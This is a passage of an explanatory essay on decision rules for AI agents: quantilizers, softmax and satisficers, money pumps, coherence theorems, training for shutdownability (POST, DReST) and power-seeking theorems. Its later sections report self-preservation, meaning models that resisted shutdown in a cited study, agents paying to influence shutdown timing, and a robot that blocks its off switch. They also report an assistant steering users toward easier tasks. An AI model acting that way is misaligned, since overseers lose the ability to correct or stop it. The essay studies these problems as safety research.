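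This menu dependence follows from the quantilizer's guarantee. On both menus, the agent makes A twice as likely as the base distribution does, which is the most that q = 1/2 allows. That leaves a third of the probability for the next-best option when C is present and none when it is absent. Softmax can satisfy both the cap and Luce's axiom, but its average score is then lower than the quantilizer's, as the earlier comparison of the two rules showed.

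The quantilizer does satisfy independence. Suppose each of the three options is replaced by a gamble that gives a 90 per cent chance of some common outcome and a 10 per cent chance of the original option. The expected utilities move closer together but stay in the same order, and a quantilizer uses only the order, so its choice probabilities don't change. The ranking by expected utility satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, but a quantilizer departs from rational choice theory by choosing at random from the top of that ranking instead of always taking the best option.

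The quantilizer also violates extremeness. If B is a coin toss between A and C, it still chooses B a third of the time. An agent that drew a utility function at random would have no reason to choose B, because A or C would always be at least as good.

### Softmax depends on the stakes

The softmax rule obeys Luce's axiom. The odds between options a and b are

[p(a) / p(b)] × exp(β × [U(a) − U(b)]),

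and no third option appears in the formula. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2020) give an axiomatic basis for softmax with unequal starting weights, which play the role of a base distribution. In their version, the sharpness also depends on how much time the agent has to decide.

Obeying Luce's axiom is weaker evidence of rationality than it sounds. A softmax agent has some chance of taking each option in its base distribution, so by the two-stage theorem it is indifferent between all of them and uses its scores only to break ties. This is a strange description of a robot that takes the main road 99.8 per cent of the time. It becomes more natural as β tends to infinity, because in the limit the agent takes only the highest-scoring options and breaks ties in proportion to the base distribution.

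The agent violates independence. If β = 2 and two options have equal base probability but utilities that differ by 1, the agent takes the better one 88 per cent of the time. If both options now have a 90 per cent chance of leading to the same third outcome, their expected utilities differ by only 0.1, and the agent takes the better one 55 per cent of the time. A maximiser would not change its decision, because the choice matters only in the remaining 10 per cent of cases, where it is the same choice as before.

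This behaviour is reasonable if the penalty on divergence represents the effort of thinking, as Ortega and colleagues propose, because a decision that will probably make no difference deserves less thought. It is harder to defend if the penalty only serves to keep the agent near a trusted distribution.

Randomising also scores higher under the penalised objective than either option alone. If the two options are worth 1 and 0, always taking the better one scores 1 − (ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.65 after the penalty, always taking the worse one scores −0.35, and the softmax mixture scores 0.72. Under the independence axiom, a mixture of two lotteries cannot be better than both. The agent has to carry out the random draw to score 0.72, because calculating the softmax probabilities and then taking the most probable option would score only 0.65.

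A softmax agent also can't both ignore duplicate options and keep the odds between the original options fixed. Suppose the robot's map lists the worse option twice under different names. If each of the three entries has the same base weight, the chance of taking the better option falls from 88 to 79 per cent. Ortega and colleagues show that splitting an option makes no difference if its base weight is split too. But the odds between the better option and the original entry for the worse one then double, from 7.4 to 14.8, which Luce's axiom forbids.

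Preferences alone can't settle how sharply a softmax agent should choose, because they don't determine the unit of utility, and the effect of β depends on that unit.

### Targets and thresholds

An agent that ranks lotteries by how close their expected value is to an aspiration of 5 violates independence. A sure outcome of 0 and a sure outcome of 10 both miss by 5, so the agent is indifferent between them. Independence then requires a coin toss between them to be just as good as either, but the agent prefers the coin toss because its expected value is exactly 5. The ranking is still complete and transitive, and it is continuous because the distance from 5 changes continuously with the probabilities.

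Designers could restore independence by writing the target into the utility function, for example by giving outcome x a utility of −|x − 5|. The coin toss is then worth −5, the same as either sure outcome. But this agent is a maximiser, so it would keep using resources to make an outcome of exactly 5 more certain. An aspiration planner has no reason to do so because it accepts an average of 5, which is also why it violates independence.

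Aspiration planners can violate monotonicity as well. An agent aiming for an average of 5, given sure outcomes of 10 and 6, always takes 6, the closest it can get. If an option worth 0 becomes available, the agent can take 10 half the time and 0 half the time. Adding the 0 can therefore raise the probability of choosing 10 from zero to one half. The rule permits this mixture but doesn't require it, since 6 and 0 in the right proportions also average 5.

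*Deliberately Stochastic* (2018) studies a general class of agents that randomise because they prefer some mixtures to the options in them. Options in that model complement one another, as the 10 and the 0 do, and this necessarily leads to violations of monotonicity. The softmax rule avoids these violations because its penalty depends on the agent's choice probabilities, not on the resulting lottery over outcomes.

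A strict satisficer is indifferent between all plans above its threshold, and we can suppose that it ranks the rest by expected utility. With a threshold of 6, it prefers a plan worth 7 to one worth 5. If each plan is changed to have a 90 per cent chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 10 per cent chance of going ahead as before, the plans are worth 9.7 and 9.5. Both are now above the threshold, so the satisficer no longer prefers the first, which violates the independence axiom.

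If this satisficer draws plans from a base distribution until one meets its threshold, it obeys Luce's axiom, because whether a plan passes depends only on that plan's score. On any one menu it behaves like a quantilizer, but it keeps the same threshold when the menu changes. A quantilizer samples from a fixed top fraction of the distribution, so its cut-off moves with the menu.

One could also say that, given two plans that pass, the satisficer neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. It would then violate completeness, although its choice from any single menu could be the same as if it were indifferent.

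### Deciding again halfway through

An agent that reconsiders its plan after learning nothing unexpected should have no reason to change it. A maximiser whose utility function and horizon stay fixed meets this standard, except when plans tie, but a quantilizer that samples a whole plan does not.

In the earlier example of two games, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1 in each, and the plan-level quantilizer with q = 0.125 samples pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Suppose it draws 0.55 and 0.97, plays the 0.55, and then quantilizes the second game afresh, drawing a new number between 0.875 and 1. If that number is 0.9, the total is 1.45, so the pair lies outside the set it first sampled from. Requantilizing the second game brings the total below 1.5 in about 2 per cent of runs.

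The larger problem is that reconsidering pushes the agent towards the extreme pairs. It ends up with both numbers above 0.875 in 44 per cent of runs, 28 times as often as under the base distribution. If it had kept to the sampled plan, this would have happened 8 times as often as under the base distribution.

The agent can reconsider safely if it remembers the original cut-off instead of reapplying q. After playing 0.55, it would sample uniformly from 0.95 to 1, the numbers that bring the total to at least 1.5. This gives every pair the same probability as the original plan-level rule. For the rest of the plan, the agent is in effect a satisficer with a threshold of 1.5.

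Softmax agents don't need to remember anything, as long as they include later penalties in the value of each state. The divergence of a whole plan is the sum of the expected divergences at its steps, so choosing a complete plan and choosing step by step are the same problem. Ortega and colleagues use this to derive the step-by-step rule from the single-decision one.

We can check this with the delivery robot. An even split in each state gives the neighbour a base probability of 1/2 and each road 1/4. With correct scores, no discounting and β = 1, softmax over the three complete plans and the soft Bellman equation both send the robot by the main road 79 per cent of the time. If the robot's values omitted the later penalty, it would drive out 88 per cent of the time, and the two methods would disagree.

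If the penalty counts, the robot would give up as much as 0.69 to have the alley closed in advance. With the alley closed, the street would be worth 8 to the robot, but with the alley open, the choice between the two is worth only 7.31. Only about 0.01 of the difference is reward that the robot expects to lose by taking the alley, and the rest is the penalty. A maximiser would never give up anything to have an option removed.

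How an agent values larger menus depends on how it accounts for its own future randomness. *Recursive Stochastic Choice* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2012) axiomatises two rules that give the same choices in a single decision but differ over time. Under the first, the standard model in applied economics, the agent always prefers to have another option, however bad. An entropy bonus has the same effect. The second rule is "error-averse" and penalises undesirable additions. Their *Dynamic Logit With Choice Aversion* (2015) generalises this to a scale of choice aversion, on which an agent prefers to remove options valued below a threshold. For the robot with a KL penalty and an even split, that threshold is the soft value of the existing menu.

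Aspiration planners rely on memory. Suppose an agent with an aspiration of 5 tosses a coin to decide between outcomes worth 0 and 10, and gets 10. If the agent still aimed for 5, it would be 5 away from its target and would choose to toss again, and the same would happen after every toss. The algorithm avoids this by updating the aspiration to 10 once the outcome is known.

Dima and colleagues include this memory in their definition of a policy, so the agent's choice depends on a stored target as well as on the state of the world. Two robots at the same market with the same choices may buy different numbers of apples because one walked there and the other took the bus. For any policy with memory, some policy without it achieves the same expected total, but the agent would have to fix that policy at the start and not reconsider.

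A satisficer needs a similar adjustment. If its threshold is an expected total of 6, a plan with an even chance of totalling 4 or 8 passes at first. After bad luck, the rest of the plan no longer passes, because the total will be 4.

Maximising over a short horizon can also be inconsistent if the horizon moves with the agent. Suppose a robot counts only rewards at the current step and the next one. At the second step it can collect 3, or it can wait and collect 5 at the third. At the first step it counts only the 3, so it plans to collect that. At the second step it also counts the 5, so it waits. The robot maximises at both steps, but the sum it maximises has changed. A fixed end date would prevent this reversal.

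### Quantile maximisation is a different rule

Economists study a rule with a similar name to quantilizing, called quantile maximisation. A quantile maximiser judges each lottery by the τ-quantile of its outcomes, for a fixed τ between 0 and 1, and takes the lottery where that quantile is highest. This is the worst outcome at τ = 0, the median at τ = 0.5 and the best outcome at τ = 1. Unlike a quantilizer, a quantile maximiser is deterministic and has no base distribution. *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) gives axioms for the whole family.

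The resulting preferences are complete and transitive but violate independence. In Rostek's example, a median maximiser compares a 0.3 chance of a prize with a 0.2 chance. The median outcome is no prize either way, so the agent is indifferent. Adding 0.25 to both chances raises them to 0.55 and 0.45. The median outcome of the first gamble is now the prize, so the agent strictly prefers that gamble.

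The agent can also reverse its plans. Suppose it first finds out whether it has won through the extra 0.25 chance. Before it finds out, it plans to take the better of the two remaining chances if it hasn't won. Once it knows that it hasn't, the median outcome is again no prize whichever chance it takes, so it would give up the better one for a cent.

Ranking lotteries by their median also violates continuity. A lottery over 0 and 10 always has a median of 0 or 10, so no such lottery is exactly as good as a sure 5.

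A quantile maximiser needs only a ranking of outcomes, not their sizes, which protects it from some errors in its scores. But it also ignores the size of rare disasters. With correct scores, a median maximiser on the street takes the alley, where the median outcome is 12, and it would do the same if a jam were worth −40 million. An agent with τ = 0.2 or lower takes the main road. The rule also doesn't help when the proxy overrates a whole plan. In the million-plan example, each plan has a single certain score, so a quantile maximiser picks the flawed plan, just as an ordinary maximiser does.

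| Rule | Monotonicity | Luce's choice axiom | Independence | Keeps to its plan when it decides again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | yes | yes, with consistent tie-breaking | yes | yes |
| Quantilizer over whole plans | no | no | yes | only if it keeps its original cut-off |
| Softmax, fixed base weights | yes | yes | no | yes, if the penalty counts as value |
| Satisficer drawing from a base distribution | yes | yes | no | only if it adjusts its threshold |
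| Aspiration planner | no | no | no | yes, if it carries its target forward |
| Quantile maximiser | yes | yes, with consistent tie-breaking | no | no |
| Maximiser with a moving horizon | yes | yes, with consistent tie-breaking | yes | no |

### Does every agent maximise something?

Rohin Shah objects that any behaviour is consistent with coherence, which could make the whole table uninformative. A policy without randomness maximises utility if we assign 1 to every history that follows the policy throughout and 0 to all others. Ortega and colleagues argue more generally that we can always construct an objective function that a given policy optimises, so calling a policy optimal means little until we know the objective.

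Randomised rules need one more step. Expected utility is linear in the agent's choice probabilities, so some fixed plan always does at least as well as a random mixture. An ordinary utility function can make a quantilizer indifferent between the plans it samples, but can't explain the proportions in which it samples them. We can fix this by including the random number that the agent draws in the history, and giving a utility of 1 to the action that the rule prescribes for that number. Similarly, menu dependence disappears if taking B when C is available counts as a different outcome from taking B when C is unavailable. With outcomes described in this much detail, every rule in the table maximises some utility function.

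The objection is correct, but the utility function it supplies has no predictive value. Someone who has watched the quantilizer choose among A, B and C can write down a history-based function that fits every choice, yet can't use it to predict what the agent will do when C is removed. From the base distribution, the scores and q, they can predict that the agent will then take A every time.

Whether a rule violates an axiom therefore depends on which outcomes we choose to count. For the delivery robot, a natural list would include parcels delivered and fire exits blocked, but not the random numbers it drew or the roads it could have taken. No utility function over that list reproduces the softmax robot's drop from 88 to 55 per cent. With the list fixed, we can also check whether the robot ends up with fewer deliveries or more blocked exits than it could have had. A function that rewards the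 robot for whatever it did cannot be used to check this.

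## Does breaking the axioms lead to avoidable losses?

The practical argument for the axioms is that an agent that breaks them can lose something and gain nothing in return. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. A money pump is a series of choices, each acceptable to the agent, that together amount to a dominated strategy.

### Circular preferences

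Suppose an agent prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, each strongly enough to pay $1 for the swap. It starts with vanilla and $10. It pays a trader $1 to swap vanilla for strawberry, $1 to swap strawberry for chocolate, and $1 to swap chocolate for vanilla. The agent now has vanilla again, but only $7.

An agent that knows which swaps are coming can escape this pump by reasoning backwards from the last one. It would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave it with vanilla and $7. It prefers to keep strawberry and $9, so it buys the strawberry and stops, which is no loss by its own standards.

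But the trader can rearrange the offers. The agent is first offered vanilla for $1. If it declines, it is offered chocolate for free, and if it declines that too, it can choose between vanilla and strawberry for free. At the last choice it would take strawberry. It prefers chocolate to strawberry, so it would accept the chocolate before reaching that choice. It also prefers vanilla to chocolate, so it pays the dollar at the start, although it could have had vanilla for free by waiting. Here foresight causes the loss, and the agent can avoid it only by acting against one of its preferences.

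### Gaps in preferences

The argument is weaker against incomplete preferences. An agent may have no preference between two options because it is indifferent or because its preferences have a gap, and adding a dollar to one option shows which. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gets the extra dollar. Someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg.

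The philosopher Ruth Chang described a money pump for such gaps in 1997. The agent can take the egg with a dollar, or move on to a choice between the album and the egg without the dollar. It has no preference between the album and either version of the egg, so it may move on and then take the egg alone, losing the dollar for nothing. This is called the single-souring money pump because it makes one option slightly worse. An agent that tosses a coin at both choices loses the dollar a quarter of the time.

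Unlike the agent with circular preferences, this one could have avoided the loss without acting against any of its preferences. It could have taken the egg and the dollar at the start, or moved on and taken the album.

### Is there a theorem?

Many writers on AI safety have made the much broader claim that we can view any agent that avoids dominated strategies as maximising the expected value of some utility function. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that a large family of "coherence theorems" supports expected utility. Others add that advanced AI systems will avoid dominated strategies and so behave like maximisers, with reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown.

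In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, replied that no theorem establishes that breaking the axioms leads to avoidable losses. The post goes through the results that people usually cite for this claim.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | preferences that satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility | they don't mention dominated strategies |
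| Dutch book arguments | an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that together lose for certain | they restrict beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | it restricts beliefs, not preferences |
| Complete class theorem | a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some beliefs that rule nothing out | it assumes complete and transitive preferences |

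Some commenters objected that these are coherence theorems in any ordinary sense, and that the post's definition of the term was so narrow that nothing could qualify. They added that few of the writers it quotes believe every advanced AI must be a perfect maximiser, since an extremely capable system might break an axiom only in some trivial situation that never arises. EJT answered that the dispute was about whether every agent that isn't a maximiser would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. EJT said this claim is weaker, but that no cited theorem implies it either.

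A better objection is that maximisers may be a simple and natural kind of agent, so developers trying to build the most capable system they can may end up with something close to one. A capable agent might also think harder about the egg and the album until it formed a preference. The lack of a theorem doesn't refute either suggestion, but both are predictions about how people will build and train agents, so they need evidence about training.

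### Remembering what one turned down

In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson tried to close the gap with a stronger money pump. In EJT's account, the argument starts from the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still ahead. By this principle, taking the egg alone at the second choice can't be irrational, because the agent doesn't prefer the album. Yet the whole sequence is irrational, since it gives up a dollar for nothing. If an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice, that choice must have been the first one, when the agent passed up the egg and the dollar. Gustafsson concludes that a rational agent must always take the egg and the dollar at the first choice. He uses this requirement to build a pump that forces an agent with incomplete preferences to accept a loss.

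Thornley rejects the starting principle as a prediction about advanced AI. An agent can follow a rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. If it passes up the egg with the dollar, it must then take the album. This rule also protects it from Gustafsson's stronger money pump.

The rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming. Suppose the agent has turned down A, and the rule forbids B because B is worse than A. Following the rule would go against the agent's preferences only if the remaining option, C, were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and an agent that knew only B and C were coming would not have turned A down.

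Steve Petersen developed this reply into a formal choice rule in 2023. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) say in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that his rule protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. They think this also casts doubt on whether rationality requires completeness, a stronger conclusion than Thornley's. The result matters for the other axioms too, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

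The researcher John Wentworth had suggested that agents with incomplete preferences should trade only for something they strictly prefer to what they hold. An agent following this rule keeps the egg and the dollar in Chang's pump. But if it starts with only the egg, and can swap it for the album and then swap the album for the egg and a dollar, it misses the dollar because it doesn't strictly prefer the album to the egg and so refuses the first swap.

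Commenters found limits to Thornley's rule. An agent that turns down a modest sure prize for a promising gamble and then loses should be free to accept a slightly smaller sure prize, but the original rule forbids this. Thornley accepted the objection and restricted the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing new since the refusal. To follow the rule, the agent also needs memory, as aspiration planners do. Its past refusals restrict its choices more and more over time, until it may act as if its preferences were complete. The reply is that this may take a very long time, or never happen.

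The rule also doesn't protect an agent from offers it didn't expect, but neither do complete preferences. An agent with complete preferences may turn down $10 because it expects to be offered $11 next, and then be offered only $9 or $8.

### A search for the missing theorem

In May 2023, *Let's look for coherence theorems* stated the disputed claim formally and found a counterexample. In its model, a player makes a series of moves in a game with a hidden state, and some outcomes are better than others. The conjecture was that every strategy that doesn't maximise expected utility is dominated by some other strategy.

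In the counterexample, a hidden number is fixed in advance. The player may pass, which gives a middling outcome, or name a whole number. If they name the hidden number, they get the worst outcome, and otherwise they get the best. No strategy dominates passing, because whichever number the player names could be the hidden one.

Yet no maximiser would pass. Let the gain from winning instead of passing be g and the loss from losing instead of passing be l. If the player thinks that number k is the hidden one with probability p(k), naming it is better than passing when

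p(k) < g / (g + l).

There are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities add up to 1, so some number is always unlikely enough. Even if losing is a million times as bad as winning is good, the player only needs a number with a probability below about one in a million.

One commenter thought the definition of dominance was too strict, since a player who always passes is refusing an excellent bet. That seems right, but the reply was that calling the bet excellent already assumes probabilities, which the theorem was supposed to derive. According to the post, the conjecture holds when only the first move matters. This must assume that the player has finitely many moves to choose from, because otherwise the player could name the number in a single move and the counterexample would return. Whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed maximum number of turns was left open.

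### What random choosers lose

A softmax agent has a score for every option, so its preferences need not have gaps or cycles. It loses money because it sometimes picks the lower-scoring option. Suppose the agent's utility is measured in dollars, β = 2, and a trader keeps asking it to hand over money for nothing. The expected losses below are original calculations that assume each agent decides on one offer at a time.

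| Agent | One request for $1 | 100 requests for 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax, base distribution accepts half the time | 11.9 cents | 49.5 cents |
| Softmax, base distribution accepts 1% of the time | 0.1 cents | 1.0 cents |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.8, base accepts half the time | 37.5 cents | 37.5 cents |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.8, base accepts 1% of the time | 0 | 0 |

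The softmax agent might refuse a single request and lose nothing, but over 100 requests it is practically certain to lose something. The trader also gains by dividing the dollar into cents, because the agent chooses almost at random when the stakes are small. Dividing the dollar doesn't change the quantilizer's expected loss, because the quantilizer uses only the ranking. For both rules, a sensible base distribution prevents nearly all of the loss.

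Whether the softmax agent loses by its own standards depends on the penalty for diverging from the base distribution. With an even base distribution, always refusing incurs a penalty of 0.35 per request, while giving in half the time costs about half a cent. If the penalty is there only to make the agent safer, and not to save effort, the designers are paying money for safety.

The payment may not be a loss for an aspiration planner. If the planner has $10 and its target is $9, it would choose to give the trader a dollar.

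These losses are in proxy utility, and a loss in proxy utility can be a gain in true utility. For the delivery robot on the street, the flawed proxy scores the alley at 9.6 and the main road at 8, but their true utilities are 1.6 and 8. If offered the main road in exchange for the alley, a maximiser refuses because it would lose 1.6 in proxy utility. A softmax robot with β = 0.5 and an even base distribution accepts 31 per cent of the time, for an expected proxy loss of 0.5 and an expected true gain of 2.0.

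If the robot starts with the main road and someone offers it the alley, the softmax version accepts 69 per cent of the time and loses 4.4 in true utility on average. The maximiser always accepts and loses 6.4. The softmax robot does better in both cases because the proxy is wrong here and it follows the proxy less closely.

Some losses still matter. If the trader drains the robot's repair budget, that is probably bad under both the proxy and the true utility. An agent that anyone can talk out of its resources one cent at a time is also easier to misuse. Designers should therefore worry most about money pumps that take things valuable under any plausible utility function.

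### Coherence takes computation

Exact coherence can also require too much computation. Suppose a courier firm must decide which of 40 parcels to accept, and the value of each depends on which others travel with it. The firm then has 2⁴⁰ possible loads to compare, or about a trillion.

The economist Modibo Camara showed in 2022 that this kind of difficulty is widespread. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the result, an agent can make fully coherent choices in reasonable time for some simple classes of utility function, but not for a large class of others.

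Such an agent can either approximately maximise its utility function and accept some incoherence, or satisfy the axioms exactly by giving up on even approximately good results. For example, the courier firm could give each parcel a fixed value and accept every parcel whose value is positive. Its choices would be perfectly coherent, but they would ignore how the parcels fit together.

Practical planners that try to maximise are therefore often incoherent too. On a hard enough problem, the realistic alternative to a soft rule is an approximate maximiser with its own inconsistencies.

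### An agent with no preference about when it stops

Thornley has proposed deliberately giving agents incomplete preferences so that they don't resist shutdown. An agent that expects to achieve more by staying on has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. Theorems by several researchers show that agents will often have a reason either to prevent or to cause their own shutdown. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) points out that these theorems assume complete preferences.

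The proposal is to train agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent is shut down. Such an agent prefers delivering two parcels before shutdown at noon to delivering one, but has no preference between either of these and delivering five before shutdown at midnight. This lack of preference must be a gap rather than indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between the long trajectory and both short ones would have to be indifferent between the short ones too.

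The researchers define preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. A POST agent therefore picks a trajectory length at random and then does as well as it can within that length.

In the real world, agents rarely choose a length directly. They choose actions that change the probabilities of different lengths. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that POST and some further conditions imply a rule called Neutrality+. Suppose lotteries X and Y make the same set of lengths possible. The agent must choose X if

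Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l),

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X given length l, and the sum runs over the possible lengths. The formula leaves out how likely each length is.

Suppose a robot has an even chance of an early shutdown, and will achieve 4 if it is shut down early and 10 if it isn't. Blocking the off switch would cut the chance of early shutdown to 10 per cent, but would lower each outcome by 1, to 3 or 9. A maximiser compares expected values of 7 and 8.4, and blocks the switch. A robot that follows Neutrality+ compares 4 + 10 with 3 + 9, and leaves the switch alone.

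The formula rules out blocking the switch only because blocking it lowers the sum. The formula also doesn't apply directly to an action that makes early shutdown impossible, because the two options would then allow different lengths. Thornley relies on further conditions to argue that the agent stays shutdownable.

### Training for neutrality

To train such agents, the researchers use a reward called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same small game many times and collects coins. Its reward for a coin worth c is

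λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where i is the number of the current run, a is how often the agent has already chosen this trajectory length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect at this length, and λ is between 0 and 1. Repeating a length reduces the reward. The agent can't remember earlier runs, so it can't simply alternate, and its best policy is to choose at random.

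With λ = 0.9, two lengths and 32 runs, an agent that always picks the same length earns at most 15.9 in total. An agent that chooses by fair coin toss and collects everything it can at each length averages 32.7 in total. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises expected reward chooses between lengths as randomly as possible and collects as much as it can at each.

Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it runs from 0 for an agent that always picks the same one to 1 for an agent that picks each with equal probability. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. In the first experiments, on small grids with a button that delays shutdown, simple agents learned to be both useful and neutral. They didn't need many more training runs than ordinary agents to learn to collect coins effectively.

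In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether this carries over to situations the agents had not seen. They trained neural networks with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. They also fine-tuned a language model on written descriptions of similar choices.

| Trained system | Usefulness in new situations | Neutrality in new situations |
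|---|---|---|
| Network trained with PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Network trained with A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

A neutrality of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one of two lengths about 79 per cent of the time, and a neutrality of 0.96 to choosing one about 62 per cent of the time. The networks were 11 and 18 per cent more useful than ones trained on an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suggest that learning to choose at random reduced overfitting.

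Choosing randomly between lengths in a game matters only as a way to get agents that won't give something up to avoid shutdown. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a later test of this on two fine-tuned language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. DReST training lowered Qwen's average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which this was the most likely choice fell from 0.59 to 0.01 for Qwen and from 0.53 to 0 for Llama.

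This is a large improvement, but a fully neutral agent would never pay. The results may also partly reflect a general increase in randomness. If a model spread its choices more evenly over all the options, paying would rarely be its most likely choice, but it would still pay fairly often.

### What neutrality costs

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the proposal gives up too much performance. The measure of usefulness does not capture the loss because it compares an agent only with others that run for the same time. Suppose an agent can collect 2 coins in a short run, or press a button and collect 100 in a long one. A neutral agent that presses the button half the time averages 51 coins, while an ordinary agent collects 100, yet the neutral agent counts as perfectly useful.

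Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes, whether or not they go to prison for evasion. That person ignores the fact that not paying makes prison more likely. Similarly, a neutral agent ignores the effect of its actions on how long it will run.

The loss can be even greater under Neutrality+. If pressing the button costs one coin and only makes a long run more likely, the agent won't press it, however many coins a long run would bring. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, but they chose it because an agent rewarded for its total would learn to prefer long runs. This loss is therefore part of the design, and it is smallest when people rather than the agent should decide how long a task lasts.

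Whether such training is worthwhile depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it. Thorstad thinks the evidence that they would resist is weak. In one study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, three of thirteen models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) kept working on mathematics problems 88 to 95 per cent of the time after a shutdown warning. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining how to comply eliminated the resistance in three leading models. Nothing harmful would have happened if the models had kept working, so the study doesn't show what they would do in a catastrophe.

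Thorstad also argues that a shutdown request is evidence that carrying on may do harm, so an agent that cares about human preferences has a reason to comply. This is a fair criticism of the theorems, which don't model such requests. The argument is less reassuring when the agent's utility function is wrong, because the agent may not care about the harm people are trying to prevent.

### Other ways to break the axioms on purpose

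Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply incomplete preferences to a problem other than shutdown. They consider an assistant that earns reward for following its current instructions. If it adds up reward across all its tasks, it has a reason to persuade its user to give it easier ones. They suggest giving the assistant complete preferences within any fixed schedule of tasks, and no preferences between different schedules. It would then work hard at each task without trying to influence what it is asked to do next. They don't claim that safety requires incomplete preferences, and they say it is unclear how to build them into large systems.

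*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that a system that assumes people have complete preferences mistakes some of their inconsistent choices for irrationality, which gives it less reason to defer to them. The people whose choices train a reward model must pick one of two answers even when they can't compare them, and they may choose differently on another occasion. A system that allows for incomplete preferences can avoid treating this inconsistency as irrational.

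Benavoli and colleagues instead give up continuity to handle shutdown. Suppose an agent gets a bonus of 100 for obeying a shutdown instruction and adds it to the value of its task. It will disobey whenever carrying on is worth more than 100, and a larger bonus only raises that threshold. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the instruction lexical priority, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean, because one consideration counts for infinitely more than another.

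Absolute priority is hard to combine with uncertainty. An agent that ranks its plans first by the probability that it will obey, and considers the task only to break ties, would abandon the whole task to reduce its chance of disobeying from one in a billion to one in two billion. Designers could treat small differences in probability as ties, but the threshold would then limit how much safety the agent may trade for performance.

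## Would a planner with a softer rule still seek power or become a maximiser?

Agents with very different goals may all seek to stay switched on, hold resources and keep their options open, because these are useful for a great many goals. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Alexander Turner and others have proved theorems that support it for maximisers, showing that in certain environments most reward functions make it best for the agent to avoid shutdown and keep its options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that this tendency persists under a wide range of decision rules, including ones softer than maximisation.

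### Three outcomes against one

Suppose a robot can switch off, which leads to a single outcome, or stay on, which lets it reach any of three others. The four outcomes have utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which can be assigned in 24 ways. The next table shows how often the robot switches off under each rule. The softmax rule has β = 1 and a uniform base distribution, and the satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 2.

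| Utility of switching off | Share of the 24 assignments | Maximiser | Softmax | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 100% | 64% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 0 | 24% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 0 | 9% | 0 |
| 0 | 25% | 0 | 3% | 0 |
| Average | | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The averages are equal because each rule depends only on the utilities. If two outcomes swap utilities, they also swap their chances of being chosen. Averaged over all 24 assignments, each outcome therefore has a one-in-four chance of being chosen, and three of the four require the robot to stay on. A softer rule makes the robot less sensitive to its utility function, but on average it doesn't make the robot more likely to switch off. Neither does minimising utility or picking an outcome at random.

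Turner and Tadepalli's theorem counts assignments instead of averaging over them. They call a rule retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever the rule favours the first set, some rearrangement of the utilities makes it favour the second. If there are always n such rearrangements, and they never produce the same assignment twice, then the rule favours the second set under at least n times as many assignments as it favours the first. In the robot example, n is 3 because we can swap the utility of switching off with that of any other outcome. The theorem applies to every rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, if the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one. It would also apply to an aspiration planner that considered only expected totals.

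### What the count leaves out

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent acts on its own values, so counting rearrangements of those values is little help in predicting what it will do. Designers don't assign utilities by shuffling them, and a small error in training is unlikely to amount to a random shuffle. For example, a delivery robot whose designers slightly undervalue quiet streets still values deliveries. This weakens the reply that slightly different training might have given an agent that accepts shutdown one of the rearrangements, so it is merely lucky.

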